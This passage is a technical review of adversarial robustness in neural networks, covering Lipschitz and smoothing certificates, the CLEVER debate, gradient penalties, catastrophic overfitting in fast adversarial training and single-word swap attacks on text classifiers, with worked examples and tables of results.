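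| Training method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| Dropout | 0.48 | 0.13 |
| Weight decay | 0.68 | 0.24 |
| Cross-Lipschitz | 0.21 | 0.17 |

Local constants were up to eight times smaller than global ones, and they gave larger radii in every comparison. Hein and Andriushchenko explain that a good classifier is nearly constant over large regions and changes sharply between them. These sharp changes determine the global constant, which applies even to inputs far from any of them.

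On MNIST, cross-Lipschitz training raised both the certified radii and the distances at which an attack succeeded, with similar or better test error. On CIFAR-10 it did not clearly improve the certified radii. Adversarial training raised both measures on both datasets, though only slightly on CIFAR-10. Random rotations, crops and similar changes to the training images did not, even when they improved accuracy.

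They also trained 32-layer residual networks on CIFAR-10. Compared with weight decay and dropout, cross-Lipschitz training increased the attack distances by a factor of two to three and slightly reduced accuracy. But they had no useful lower bound for networks of that depth, so they could not certify the networks' robustness.

### Global Lipschitz constants and the factor √2

A common certificate uses one constant $L$ for the whole vector of logits. If the ℓ2 length of the change in logits, $\|\Delta z\|_2$, is never more than $L$ times the ℓ2 length of the perturbation, then no flip is possible while

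$$\min_{j\ne c} m_j > \sqrt2\,L\,\epsilon$$

Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, give a short proof of the factor $\sqrt2$. For rival class $j$ to tie with the predicted class $c$, its logit must gain at least $m_j$ on that of $c$, so $m_j \le |\Delta z_j| + |\Delta z_c|$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this sum is at most $\sqrt2\,\|\Delta z\|_2$. A change of +1 in one logit and −1 in the other, with the rest unchanged, reaches this bound, so no smaller factor works in general. Bounding each term separately by $\|\Delta z\|_2$ gives a looser factor of 2, because two coordinates of the same vector can't both reach that limit at once.

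The factor depends on the norm. When the same ℓp norm measures inputs and logits, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) write it as $2^{(p-1)/p}$ in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*. The factor is 1 for ℓ1 and 2 for ℓ∞. In the ℓ∞ case, a margin changes by at most $\gamma$ if no logit changes by more than $\gamma/2$. In *FragileFlow*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) apply this rule to small variations in a model's weights.

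In the affine example, $L$ is the largest singular value of the matrix of logit gradients, about 4.70. The smallest margin is 1, so the certified radius is $1/(\sqrt2\times4.70) \approx 0.151$, compared with a true distance of 0.4. With a factor of 2 instead of $\sqrt2$, the radius would be 0.106. Most of the gap arises because the bound combines B's small margin with a slope due mainly to C. Bounding each gradient difference separately pairs each margin with its own slope and recovers 0.4.

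A tight $L$ is hard to obtain for deep networks. Multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants gives a valid $L$, but usually a very loose one, because it assumes that the direction each layer stretches most is also the direction the next layer stretches most. Zhang and colleagues describe numerical bounds of this kind on standard pretrained networks as vacuous. The alternative is a Lipschitz network, whose architecture guarantees a small constant, but this constraint reduces accuracy on unmodified inputs and prevents the use of existing pretrained classifiers.

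### Estimating the local constant from samples

CLEVER estimates the largest gradient norm in the ball but does not prove an upper bound on it. For a chosen rival, it draws random points in the ball, computes the norm of the gradient difference at each, and records the largest value in each batch. It then fits a distribution to these maxima.

When a quantity has a finite maximum, the largest of many draws from it often follows a reverse Weibull distribution, which has an upper endpoint. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) describes how CLEVER uses the fitted endpoint to estimate the local Lipschitz constant. The CLEVER score is either the margin divided by that estimate or the ball's radius, whichever is smaller.

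The method is fast enough to use on ImageNet classifiers. Weng, Zhang and colleagues report that its scores agreed with relative robustness measured using strong attacks. They present it as the first robustness measure that does not depend on an attack and works for any neural network.

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that CLEVER only estimates a bound and doesn't guarantee one. His counterexample rounds each input coordinate to a fixed set of levels before passing it to an ordinary network that is easy to fool. The combined function is flat almost everywhere, so the gradient is zero at the random points CLEVER samples, and CLEVER treats the function as constant. Apart from a small loss of input precision, the network is as easy to fool as before.

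CLEVER's assumptions exclude functions with jumps, but Goodfellow answers that objection by replacing each jump with a narrow ramp. The function then has a finite Lipschitz constant, but random samples almost never land on the ramps, where the slope is steepest. For a single input coordinate, if ramps take up one millionth of each step, the chance that any of 20,000 random points lands on one is only about 2%.

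He also points out that rounding on a computer can produce the same effect by accident, for example when a saturated unit's gradient becomes exactly zero. CLEVER gives no warning when this happens, so a user who gets a good score can't tell whether the network is robust or the estimate has failed. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) likewise says that CLEVER has a soundness problem.

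Weng and colleagues replied that CLEVER is a tool for network designers, who know what their own network does to its input. If the network includes a rounding step, the designer can treat that step as the identity function during the backward pass to recover the gradient of the underlying network. CLEVER also uses logits, which avoids softmax saturation, and its random points may fall outside a small region where the gradient is misleading.

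They tested the reply on a 121-layer ImageNet classifier, with and without two input transformations that hide gradients. The table gives average ℓ2 scores for 100 images and three choices of target class. The last row gives the average distance at which a strong attack succeeded.

| | Second-ranked class | Random class | Least likely class |
|---|---|---|---|
| No transformation | 0.142 | 0.356 | 0.447 |
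| Rounding to 3 bits | 0.102 | 0.262 | 0.347 |
| JPEG compression | 0.115 | 0.278 | 0.363 |
| Attack distance | 0.206 | 0.528 | 0.661 |

Hiding the gradients did not raise the scores, so the identity trick works for transformations that the evaluator knows about. Goodfellow had already noted that a user who recognises the problem might be able to remove it. The reply doesn't address failures that nobody has noticed, and it doesn't turn the estimate into a proof.

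Every average score in the table is below the corresponding attack distance, as expected if the scores are lower bounds. This is only weak evidence that they are, because a score could be below the attack distance and still exceed the true distance to a flip.

Weng and colleagues estimated the curvature-corrected radius in the same way, using random points to estimate the Hessian's largest norm. On a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network, the two scores were close on average, and both were about four to seven times smaller than the attack distances. The curvature version gave the higher score on 82% of images when the target was the second-ranked class, but on only 24% when the target was random. Neither version is consistently better, which fits the theory, since each discards some information that the other uses.

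### A probability bound that adds nothing

Some arguments turn a Lipschitz constant into a limit on how often random perturbations flip a prediction. Writing $m$ for the smallest margin, the limit is

$$\Pr(\text{flip}) \le \min\left(1,\;\frac{2L\epsilon}{m}\right)$$

The bound on flips comes from Markov's inequality, by which the probability that a non-negative quantity reaches $m$ is at most its mean divided by $m$. Here the quantity is the change in the margin, whose mean is at most $2L\epsilon$.

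Kalita and Singh show that this bound is never informative. If $m \le 2L\epsilon$, it equals 1, and no probability can exceed 1. If $m > 2L\epsilon$, the deterministic certificate already rules out every flip, so the flip probability is zero. In the affine example, no flip is possible with a budget of 0.05 or 0.2, but the bound is 0.47 for the first budget and 1 for the second.

The mistake is using the same number for the mean and the maximum. $2L\epsilon$ limits the change in margin on every draw, and it does not depend on how the draws are distributed within that limit. Markov's inequality could give a useful value between 0 and 1 with a measured average of $\|\Delta z\|_2$ over the noise. The Gaussian formula for noise also uses the distribution of the perturbation.

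The bound also needs a single limit on size that covers every kind of perturbation, but pixel distance can be a poor predictor of the effect on a classifier. Kalita and Singh tested four ImageNet networks adapted to CIFAR-10 and found that JPEG compression moved the images an average ℓ2 distance of 9.3 and changed 21.7% of predictions. Increasing brightness by 10% moved the images farther, by 19.1, but changed 2.8% of predictions.

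Suppose someone measures the logit change $\Delta z$ for each pair of images, selects the pairs whose margin exceeds $\sqrt2\,\|\Delta z\|_2$, and finds no flips among them. The inequality guarantees that result for any classifier, so the experiment tests only whether the code is correct, even though it can appear to confirm the certificate.

Their alternative uses no Lipschitz constant. They apply six mild alterations to each image in a separate calibration set and record $\sqrt2$ times the largest logit change for that image. To limit errors to 5% with 1,000 calibration images, they set the threshold at the 951st smallest of these values and certify any new image whose margin exceeds it. If the new image comes from the same distribution as the calibration images, the probability that the rule certifies it and one of the six alterations flips it is at most 5%.

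The bound held in all 84 runs. It is an average over images, so it does not guarantee any particular prediction. It also applies only to changes like those used in calibration, such as a 2-degree rotation or slight blurring. It does not cover perturbations found by searching for the worst case.

### What certification achieves now

A curvature certificate for a deep network needs a proven bound on the Hessian throughout a ball, but Weng and colleagues only estimated one in their experiments. In their 2026 account of certified defences, Zhang and colleagues name randomised smoothing and Lipschitz networks as the strongest methods against ℓ2 perturbations. They do not include curvature bounds in their list of families.

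Randomised smoothing replaces the classifier with a majority vote over many copies of the input, each with different Gaussian noise. If the noisy copies receive class $c$ with probability $q$ above one half, the vote provably stays at $c$ for every perturbation of ℓ2 size less than

$$\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(q)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function. To see where this comes from, suppose the original classifier has a flat boundary. Moving the input a distance $s$ straight towards it lowers the probability of class $c$ from $q$ to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(q)-s/\sigma)$, which reaches one half at the radius above. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result from hypothesis testing, shows that no other shape of boundary can make the probability fall faster.

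This is the same distance we would calculate from the flip rate under noise by assuming a linear model. It is only an estimate for the original classifier, because small pockets of another class may lie nearby. Such pockets hardly affect the vote, so the distance is a guarantee for the smoothed classifier. In the affine example with $\sigma = 0.4$, the classifier assigns noisy copies to A with probability 0.835, and the certified radius is 0.390.

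The guarantee doesn't apply to the original classifier, which may disagree with the certified one even on unmodified inputs. Since $q$ is estimated from a finite sample, the certificate holds with a chosen level of confidence. According to Zhang and colleagues, each prediction takes hundreds to thousands of forward passes, too many for real-time use.

Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues, in *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing*, use more of the information from those passes by adding the gradient of the smoothed classifier to the certificate. This gradient exists even when the original classifier outputs only labels, and they estimate it from the same noisy samples. The safe region then extends furthest in the direction that raises the predicted class's probability and least in the opposite direction.

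The new ℓ2 radius is never smaller than the standard one, and the two are equal only when the classifier is linear. The gain was small because the least safe direction determines the ℓ2 radius. Gains were larger for ℓ1 budgets and for perturbations confined to one colour channel, because those limits can exclude that direction.

Smoothing is much weaker against ℓ∞ perturbations. Earlier proofs, which Mohapatra and colleagues cite, show that certificates based on $q$ alone cannot give ℓ∞ radii much above the order of $1/\sqrt d$ while accuracy stays high. Mohapatra and colleagues argue that higher derivatives could overcome this limit, since all the derivatives together determine a Gaussian-smoothed classifier. But accurately estimating even the first derivative required specially designed methods, because the obvious estimators need far too many samples.

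Zhang and colleagues avoid both smoothing and retraining by certifying something weaker. The prediction may change, but their detector is designed to reject any input that an attacker has pushed across a boundary. If the attacker's budget is small and the network's slope is limited, such an input can't get far past the boundary, so its margin must be small. On a network built to have a Lipschitz constant of 1, the detector is guaranteed to catch every such input.

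For a standard CIFAR-10 classifier, the constant has to be estimated locally. The detector rejected every successful attack tried within the budget, and between 62% and 82% of those rejections also met the conditions for a formal certificate. Checking the conditions requires the unmodified input, which a deployed detector doesn't have. The detector also raises false alarms. At an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, one version rejected 93.6% of unmodified images, and adversarial training of the classifier reduced this to 32.2%.

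## How accurate the estimate is in trained networks

A certificate has to cover the worst function consistent with the available information about a network, so a small certified radius doesn't mean that the linear estimate is poor on a typical image. Researchers test the estimate by comparing it with the actual change in a trained network's log-probabilities. Its accuracy depends on how far the input moves and how the network was trained.

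### Predicted and measured crossing points

Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues (2017), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples*, tested where the estimate puts the crossing point, the distance at which a rival's logit overtakes the predicted class's. They moved each image along the loss gradient, in the direction $u = \nabla L/\|\nabla L\|_2$. At first order, rival $j$ draws level after a step of length

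$$\hat\epsilon_j = \frac{m_j}{g_j\cdot u}$$

if the denominator is positive. The smallest of these distances is the predicted crossing point. In the running example, this gives the 0.462 that an attacker following the loss gradient needs to reach C. B has a negative denominator and never catches up in this direction.

For a single training image, the logits closely followed their predicted straight lines when the step was small, and the top two crossed near the predicted point. Across every image in the MNIST test set, predicted and measured crossing points agreed better the closer an image was to its crossing point. These results appear only in plots, with no average error, so it is unclear how quickly the estimate gets worse for images further from a boundary.

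Cubuk and colleagues tested the linear model on whole datasets. If the model holds and the slopes are similar from image to image, a step of size $\epsilon$ changes the predicted class of images whose margin over the second-ranked class is below some multiple of $\epsilon$. If margins near zero are about equally common at every size, the share of images that change class should grow in proportion to $\epsilon$. They fitted the loss of accuracy to a power of $\epsilon$ and found exponents between 0.9 and 1.3 for the sign method, its ℓ2 version and projected gradient descent. The exponents fell in this range on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and even for a network trained on randomly shuffled labels.

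On ImageNet, the pattern held up to an $\epsilon$ of 0.2 on the 0 to 255 pixel scale, where the networks had already lost 10% to 25% of their accuracy. The loss leveled off at larger steps. The exponents are weaker evidence than the crossing points, because an estimate that was wrong by the same factor on every image would produce the same exponent.

### Linear pieces and changes of slope

A ReLU network is affine until the input to one of its units changes sign. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, use this to find every point on a line where the network's slope can change. The inputs to the first layer's units vary linearly along the line, so their zero crossings are easy to calculate. These crossings divide the line into segments within which the inputs to the next layer also vary linearly, so the same calculation can be repeated layer by layer.

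They applied it to lines running from MNIST and CIFAR-10 test images to versions that the sign method had altered enough to change the prediction. The lines crossed many pieces, whereas each would lie in a single piece if the network were linear over the whole step. They also usually crossed more pieces than lines of the same length in random directions. For ordinarily trained networks on one of the datasets, the median ratio of the attack-direction count to the random-direction count was 1.36. The middle half of the ratios ran from 0.99 to 1.76, so about a quarter of the lines had no extra pieces in the attack direction.

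The number of pieces is a poor guide to the size of the error. When a line crosses a ReLU boundary, one unit switches on or off, and the slope changes by that unit's contribution. Suppose a margin's slope starts at 5 and the line crosses 100 boundaries that alternately raise and lower the slope by 0.01. The slope never moves more than 0.01 from 5, so the linear estimate is almost exact. A single boundary that changed the slope from 5 to −1 would cause a much larger error.

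Another of their experiments shows that counting pieces can greatly overstate their effect. Integrated gradients, a method for attributing a prediction to pixels, averages the gradient along a line from a black image to the photograph. An exact calculation needs one gradient per piece, an average of 2,583, 3,579 and 14,065 gradients on three CIFAR-10 networks. Sampling an average of 92, 92 and 223 points came within 5% of the exact answer, excluding images that needed more than 1,000 points. Many pieces must therefore have had similar gradients, or differences that averaged out. The linear estimate, however, uses only the gradient at the start of the line.

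Sotoudeh and Thakur also compared that starting gradient with the gradient in each of the other pieces between an image and its adversarial version. The average difference, weighted by the length of each piece, was more than 250%. They conclude that the tangent plane approximates these networks poorly, and reject Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation of adversarial examples, which was based on linearity.

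The 250% figure is strong evidence that gradients change along an attack, but it doesn't directly measure the error in the estimated margin, which depends only on the gradient's component along the perturbation. In the running example, $g_C$ could change from (−3, −4) to (7, −11.5), a change 250% as long as the original gradient, and the slope along (−0.6, −0.8) would still be 5. The two studies also cover different distances. Cubuk and colleagues found the best agreement for images close to a boundary, whereas Sotoudeh and Thakur followed every line far enough to reach a misclassified image.

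### Why the estimate fails

In a ReLU network, the estimate is exact until the perturbation reaches the first boundary between pieces. Many newer networks use smooth units such as GELU, a rounded version of ReLU, so their slopes change continuously. In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024), Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba measured the curvature of the loss for one such network, a Swin vision transformer that classifies ImageNet images. The largest curvature in any direction, divided by the length of the gradient, averaged about 10,000 after ordinary training and 2.17 after adversarial training, but varied very widely between images.

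If this ratio is $C$, the second-order term can be as large as the linear one at an ℓ2 distance of $2/C$. The average ratios give distances of 0.0002 and 0.92. Changing every pixel value of a 224 by 224 colour image by 4/255, a standard budget on ImageNet, moves the image an ℓ2 distance of about 6.1. Even the adversarially trained network could therefore be far from linear over that distance, although a particular perturbation may be in a direction with much less curvature than the worst one.

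Gradient masking is a more misleading failure, in which the gradient at the input is close to zero or dominated by noise even though a damaging perturbation exists nearby. Softmax saturation, rounded inputs and tiny ripples in the margin can all cause it. For example, adding $0.001\sin(10{,}000u)$ to a margin changes it by at most 0.001 but can change its slope by up to 10, enough to reverse the slope of 5 in the running example.

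Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues' figures for an ordinarily trained ResNet-50 appear to include a case of gradient masking. Ten steps of projected gradient descent left the network correct on 0.25% of 10,000 ImageNet images. The loss gradient had an average ℓ1 norm of 0.030 where the attack failed, compared with 3,021 where it succeeded. AutoAttack, which does not rely on cross-entropy gradients alone, reduced accuracy to zero, so the images with tiny gradients could also be flipped.

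### Checking the estimate

The simplest check is to apply a perturbation at several sizes, run the network each time, and compare the measured change with the estimate. The table shows this comparison for two functions. In the first, the curved version of the running example, C gains $5u+5u^2$ on A after a distance $u$. In the second, C gains nothing until $u = 0.05$ and then gains 5 per unit of distance.

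| Size | Curved: estimate | Curved: true change | Flat start: estimate | Flat start: true change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.00 | 2.80 | 0 | 1.75 |
| 0.2 | 1.00 | 1.20 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.2625 | 0 | 0 |

For the curved function, halving the size of the input change halves the relative error, as the Taylor expansion predicts. For the function with a flat start, the estimate matches the true change at 0.05 but misses all of it at 0.4, so the sizes tested should include the full budget. Very small sizes are also unreliable, because rounding errors can be larger than the change being measured.

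This checks only one direction, and with a masked gradient the practitioner may not know which direction to try. Repeating an attack from random starting points within the budget helps, because the gradient may be informative at those points even if it is zero at the original input. In the function with a flat start, the slope is the correct value of 5 at any starting point beyond 0.05.

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues ran a longer series of checks on a Swin transformer that they had trained to have small gradients, which makes masking an obvious suspicion:

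- They created adversarial examples on another network and transferred them. Accuracy was 63.59%, compared with 54% when a 100-step attack used the network's own gradients. If the transferred examples had done more damage, the network's own gradients would have been suspect.
- They ran AutoAttack, including its gradient-free attack, and accuracy fell to 51.58%.
- They doubled the number of iterations in most of AutoAttack's components, which raised its success rate by only 0.02%.
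- They increased the budget until accuracy approached zero. Every classifier must fail when the budget is large enough, so accuracy that levels off above zero is a sign that the attack has stopped working.

Passing these checks makes masking less likely, but can't rule out a flip that every attack missed.

### Training against the linear attack

Engineers can also train a network to withstand the perturbation that the gradient picks out. In the original version of adversarial training, the loss for each image is the average of its loss before and after a single-step attack. To first order, the best perturbation within the budget raises the loss by $\epsilon\|\nabla L\|_*$, so

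$$\tfrac12\big[L(x)+L(x+\delta)\big] \approx \tfrac12\big[L(x)+L(x)+\epsilon\|\nabla L(x)\|_*\big] = L(x)+\tfrac{\epsilon}{2}\|\nabla L(x)\|_*$$

To first order, augmenting training with single-step attacks is equivalent to penalizing the dual norm of the input gradient. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues state this for any norm used to limit the attack. The sign method corresponds to an ℓ1 penalty, and ℓ2 attacks correspond to an ℓ2 penalty called double backpropagation, which dates from 1991. Training only on the attacked images doubles the penalty's weight from $\epsilon/2$ to $\epsilon$.

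In practice, engineers hold $\delta$ fixed while they update the weights, even though $\delta$ depends on the weights through the gradient. The equivalence still holds for the sign method because a small enough change in the weights doesn't flip the sign of any nonzero gradient entry.

In the running example, $\|\nabla L\|_1$ is 0.385. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.01, the penalty adds 0.00193 to the loss and augmentation adds 0.00204, about 6% more. With a budget of 0.1, the Taylor expansion behind the equivalence between the two is less accurate, and augmentation adds 0.0329, 71% more than the penalty's 0.0193.

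Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested the estimate by training small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with several methods at many strengths. Each gradient penalty produced almost the same gradient norms, accuracy and flip risk as the matching form of augmentation. Networks with the same average gradient norm had nearly the same flip risk, regardless of the training method. Training on iterated attacks gave a similar trade-off between accuracy and flip risk.

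These results support the first-order account of vulnerability only for small perturbations. The attacks used to measure flip risk could change each pixel by at most 0.5% of its range, about a sixth of the 8/255 limit now common on CIFAR-10. The comparison also used averages over many images, so it doesn't show that the estimate is accurate for any single image.

### Gradient penalties on ImageNet

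Earlier attempts to use gradient penalties on large datasets had done much worse than adversarial training. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues got a different result with the Swin transformer. They minimised

$$0.8\,L + 1.2\,\frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\,\|\nabla L\|_1$$

with $\epsilon = 4/255$. Dividing by $\sigma$ (0.225) converts the budget to the units in which the network receives its pixels. Relative to the loss, the penalty's weight is 1.5 times the converted budget, three times the weight that single-step augmentation implies. The network trained only on unmodified images. The table gives its accuracy under AutoAttack at three ℓ∞ budgets.

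| Training | No attack | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | Seconds per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.75 |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% | 1.85 |
| Adversarial, three steps | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% | 2.94 |

At 4/255, training with the penalty achieved 92% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training and took 63% as much time per batch. The gap in robust accuracy was much smaller at the lower budgets, as expected of a first-order method. This may be partly because the adversarial training targeted 4/255, and training for a smaller budget might have widened the gap.

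The type of activation unit made a large difference. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues took a pretrained ResNet-50, replaced its ReLU units with one of two smooth alternatives, and trained each version both ways.

| Units | Gradient penalty, no attack | Gradient penalty, AutoAttack | Adversarial training, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.94% | 6.82% | 31.60% |
| GELU | 60.34% | 30.00% | 32.64% |
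| SiLU | 61.84% | 30.58% | 33.40% |

Minimising the penalty requires differentiating the input gradient with respect to the weights. In a ReLU network, the input gradient jumps when a unit switches on or off, and its derivative misses those jumps. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues argue that gradient descent on the penalty is therefore not guaranteed to work. Adversarial training only differentiates the loss, which has kinks but no jumps.

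But smooth units aren't always essential. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues had used ReLU networks successfully on CIFAR-10, though with smaller images and perturbations. Even with smooth units, the ImageNet training could collapse without an adaptive optimiser and a low initial learning rate.

A penalty on the gradient at the input doesn't directly control the gradient anywhere else. At the original images, the two robust Swin transformers had nearly the same average gradient length and curvature. Along the path of a five-step attack, both grew faster in the network trained with the penalty, and beyond the image's immediate surroundings, so did the loss. This probably explains part of that network's lower robust accuracy at 4/255.

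### Catastrophic overfitting

Single-step adversarial training takes far less computation than training on iterated attacks, but it can lead to catastrophic overfitting. When this happens, the network still withstands the single-step attack used in training, but its accuracy under iterated attacks collapses, often within one epoch (one pass through the training data).

The derivation of the gradient penalty suggests how this can happen. Augmentation trains the network to have a low loss at the end of the attack step. If the loss is nearly linear, the network can achieve this only by reducing the slope of the loss. Otherwise, the loss can start with a steep slope and curve back down by the end of the step. Suppose the loss rises by $5u - 12.5u^2$ at distance $u$ in the attack direction. At $u = 0.4$, the linear estimate is a rise of 2, but the true rise is zero. A network trained with steps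 of exactly 0.4 appears robust, although a step of half that size raises the loss by 0.5.

*SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern in networks after catastrophic overfitting and calls it epsilon overfitting. A network trained with sign-method steps of 8/255 had high accuracy against steps of 6/255, but its accuracy dropped sharply at 2/255. Testing the single-step attack at several sizes therefore exposes a failure that testing only at the training size would miss.

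*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) linked catastrophic overfitting to a loss of linearity, measured by gradient alignment. This is the cosine between input gradients at different points within the perturbation budget, and it is 1 if the gradient's direction doesn't change. In a deep network, alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch when catastrophic overfitting began. Catastrophic overfitting also occurred in a network with a single convolutional layer, where setting one filter to zero raised alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. That filter had therefore caused most of the nonlinearity.

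Pan (2026) followed the collapse in more detail in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with sign-method steps of 8/255 and saving its weights every 100 batches. The table compares the last checkpoint before the collapse with the next one.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unmodified images | 73% | 80% |
| Accuracy under a ten-step attack | 44% | 11% |
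| Cosine between the training attack and a ten-step attack | 0.82 | 0.00 |

The single-step direction had become perpendicular to the direction an iterated attack finds. Meanwhile, accuracy under a weak three-step attack rose to 86%, so anyone relying on that attack would have thought the network was getting more robust. Pan identifies this as gradient masking. The images that failed earliest tended to be those with the smallest margins in the healthy network.

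Starting the attack from a random point, an early remedy, doesn't always work. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a Swin transformer on ImageNet this way, and the model collapsed after about 43 epochs. By epoch 57, its accuracy was 52% under the sign method but 9.78% under a 100-step attack. The transformer trained with a gradient penalty did not collapse.

There are several explanations for what triggers the collapse:

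- *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) points to training images whose loss falls after the attack step, when it should rise. A few of these appear before the collapse, and the work reports that a penalty on them prevents it.
- *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) finds that the network almost completely loses the features that several classes share.
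- *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the failure to a backdoor attack, in which a network learns to react to a particular trigger pattern.
- Pan attributes it to weights drifting in directions that barely affect the training loss. Along straight paths between averaged weights and collapsed ones, the training loss varied by no more than 7.5%, while accuracy under the ten-step attack fell by 69% to 77% of its value.

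These accounts are mostly compatible, since they describe different parts of the same event. They all require some nonlinearity, because if the loss were exactly linear throughout the budget, one sign step would already be the best ℓ∞ attack. But nonlinearity doesn't always lead to the collapse. Sivashankar (2021), in *Local Linearity and Double Descent in Catastrophic Overfitting*, found with a simple network that high local linearity may be enough to prevent the collapse but isn't necessary.

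### Local-linearity penalties and newer remedies

Writing $R$ for the remainder of the linear estimate, the loss anywhere within the budget satisfies

$$L(x+\delta) \le L(x) + \epsilon\|\nabla L(x)\|_* + \max_{\|\delta'\|\le\epsilon}|R(\delta')|$$

A gradient penalty reduces the second term on the right. Local-linearity penalties target the third term, which single-step training does not control. Training can only estimate the maximum, and only at the training images, so a low penalty does not prove that the maximum is small.

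*Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) introduced a regulariser of this type to make adversarial training faster. When the loss is strongly curved, an attack can fail to find a damaging perturbation in a few steps, so training needs many attack steps per image. Fewer are enough if the loss stays nearly linear. The paper reports training a robust ImageNet network five times as fast as with standard adversarial training.

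Other penalties target catastrophic overfitting. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* proposes a penalty that keeps gradients aligned. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) penalises the error of the linear approximation. It also rescales the attack step, because it attributes the overfitting mainly to the sign method's fixed step size.

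Alignment is an incomplete measure of linearity because it ignores changes in the gradient's length. If the gradient doubles in length without turning, the alignment is 1, but an estimate based on the starting gradient would be too small. Penalties also add computation, which reduces the advantage of single-step training.

Teymourian and colleagues avoid most of that computation by reusing gradients that training already produces. They take the cosine between the gradient used to build the attack and the gradient at the attacked image. In one run, this cosine began to fall at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before accuracy under single-step attacks visibly diverged from accuracy under iterated attacks. Pan likewise saw a decline over the 200 to 300 batches before the collapse, which is too short a warning for checks made once per epoch.

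Their training method, SORA, uses the same two gradients to choose the step size. Let $v$ be the slope at the end of a step divided by the slope at the start, both measured in the attack direction. If the slope changes steadily over a step of length $\alpha_0$, it reaches zero, and the loss reaches its peak, at

$$\alpha^* = \frac{\alpha_0}{1-v}$$

In the bent loss above, the slope goes from 5 to −5 over a step of 0.4, so $v = -1$ and the formula gives 0.2, where the loss peaks. When the loss is nearly linear, $v$ is close to 1 and the formula gives a long step, up to a fixed limit. SORA uses a running average of $v$ and draws a random step size for each pixel between zero and $\alpha^*$, so the network can't adapt to a single size. Teymourian and colleagues report that SORA consistently prevented catastrophic overfitting across datasets and architectures with the same settings.

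Pan's remedy corrects the weights and leaves the attack unchanged. During training, he keeps a running average of the weights, which changes much more slowly than the weights do. When accuracy under a ten-step attack on held-out images drops by more than a threshold, he resets the weights to that average. His training loss also keeps the logits for original and attacked images close.

Half of the CIFAR-10 runs with this loss collapsed without resets, but none did with them. With resets, accuracy under AutoAttack averaged 50.45% over four runs on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100 it was 27.15%, slightly higher than with multi-step adversarial training, and training took about half the computation. Resetting did not fix plain sign-method training, where the average eventually drifts as well. The method also needs an iterated attack to detect the collapse, since the training loss barely changes when it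 happens.

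## Language models: hidden states, word swaps and paraphrases

Text consists of discrete tokens, so an attacker can't change it by arbitrarily small amounts, as they can with a pixel. But a language model starts by looking up a vector for each token, its embedding, and the rest of the computation is continuous. We can therefore take gradients with respect to the embeddings and the hidden states that later layers compute for each token position.

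Only the vectors in a language model's embedding table correspond to text, so the smallest change to a word is the distance from its embedding to the nearest other one, which may already be too far for a linear estimate. A researcher can check the estimate at half the size by running the network at the midpoint between two embeddings, but no sentence produces that input. Inserting or deleting a word moves every later token to a new position, so subtracting one input from the other, position by position, compares unrelated tokens.

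### Swapping one word

HotFlip, a 2017 method for testing text classifiers, applies the expansion to a single swap. If word $b$ replaces word $a$ at position $i$, the perturbation is the new embedding minus the old one at that position and zero everywhere else, so

$$\Delta f \approx (e_b - e_a)\cdot\nabla_{e_i} f$$

HotFlip uses the loss as $f$. One backward pass gives the gradient at every position, and estimating each swap's effect then takes one dot product. This saves a lot of computation, since a 43-word news article and a vocabulary of 30,000 words allow 1.29 million swaps.

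With a finite list of words, the dual norm no longer gives the attacker's maximum, because there may be no word in the best direction. The linearised flip condition becomes

$$m_j \le \max_b\,(e_b-e_a)\cdot g_j$$

where $g_j$ is the gradient difference at position $i$ and $b$ ranges over the allowed words. For example, suppose the two coordinates of the running example are the embedding of one word, and three other words could replace it.

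| Replacement | $e_b-e_a$ | B's gain on A (needs 1) | C's gain on A (needs 2) | Estimated change in $\log p_A$ | True change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word 1 | (−0.5, −0.1) | −0.1 | 1.9 | −0.147 | −0.398 |
| Word 2 | (0, 1.1) | 1.1 | −4.4 | +0.127 | −0.338 |
| Word 3 | (0.3, −0.4) | −0.4 | 0.7 | +0.035 | −0.011 |

All three words are farther away than the nearest boundary, which is at an ℓ2 distance of 0.4, but only word 2 flips the prediction. Testing the words in order of A's estimated log-probability, lowest first, would leave word 2 until last. This can't happen with only two classes, because both estimates then give the same order.

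### Ranking swaps before testing them

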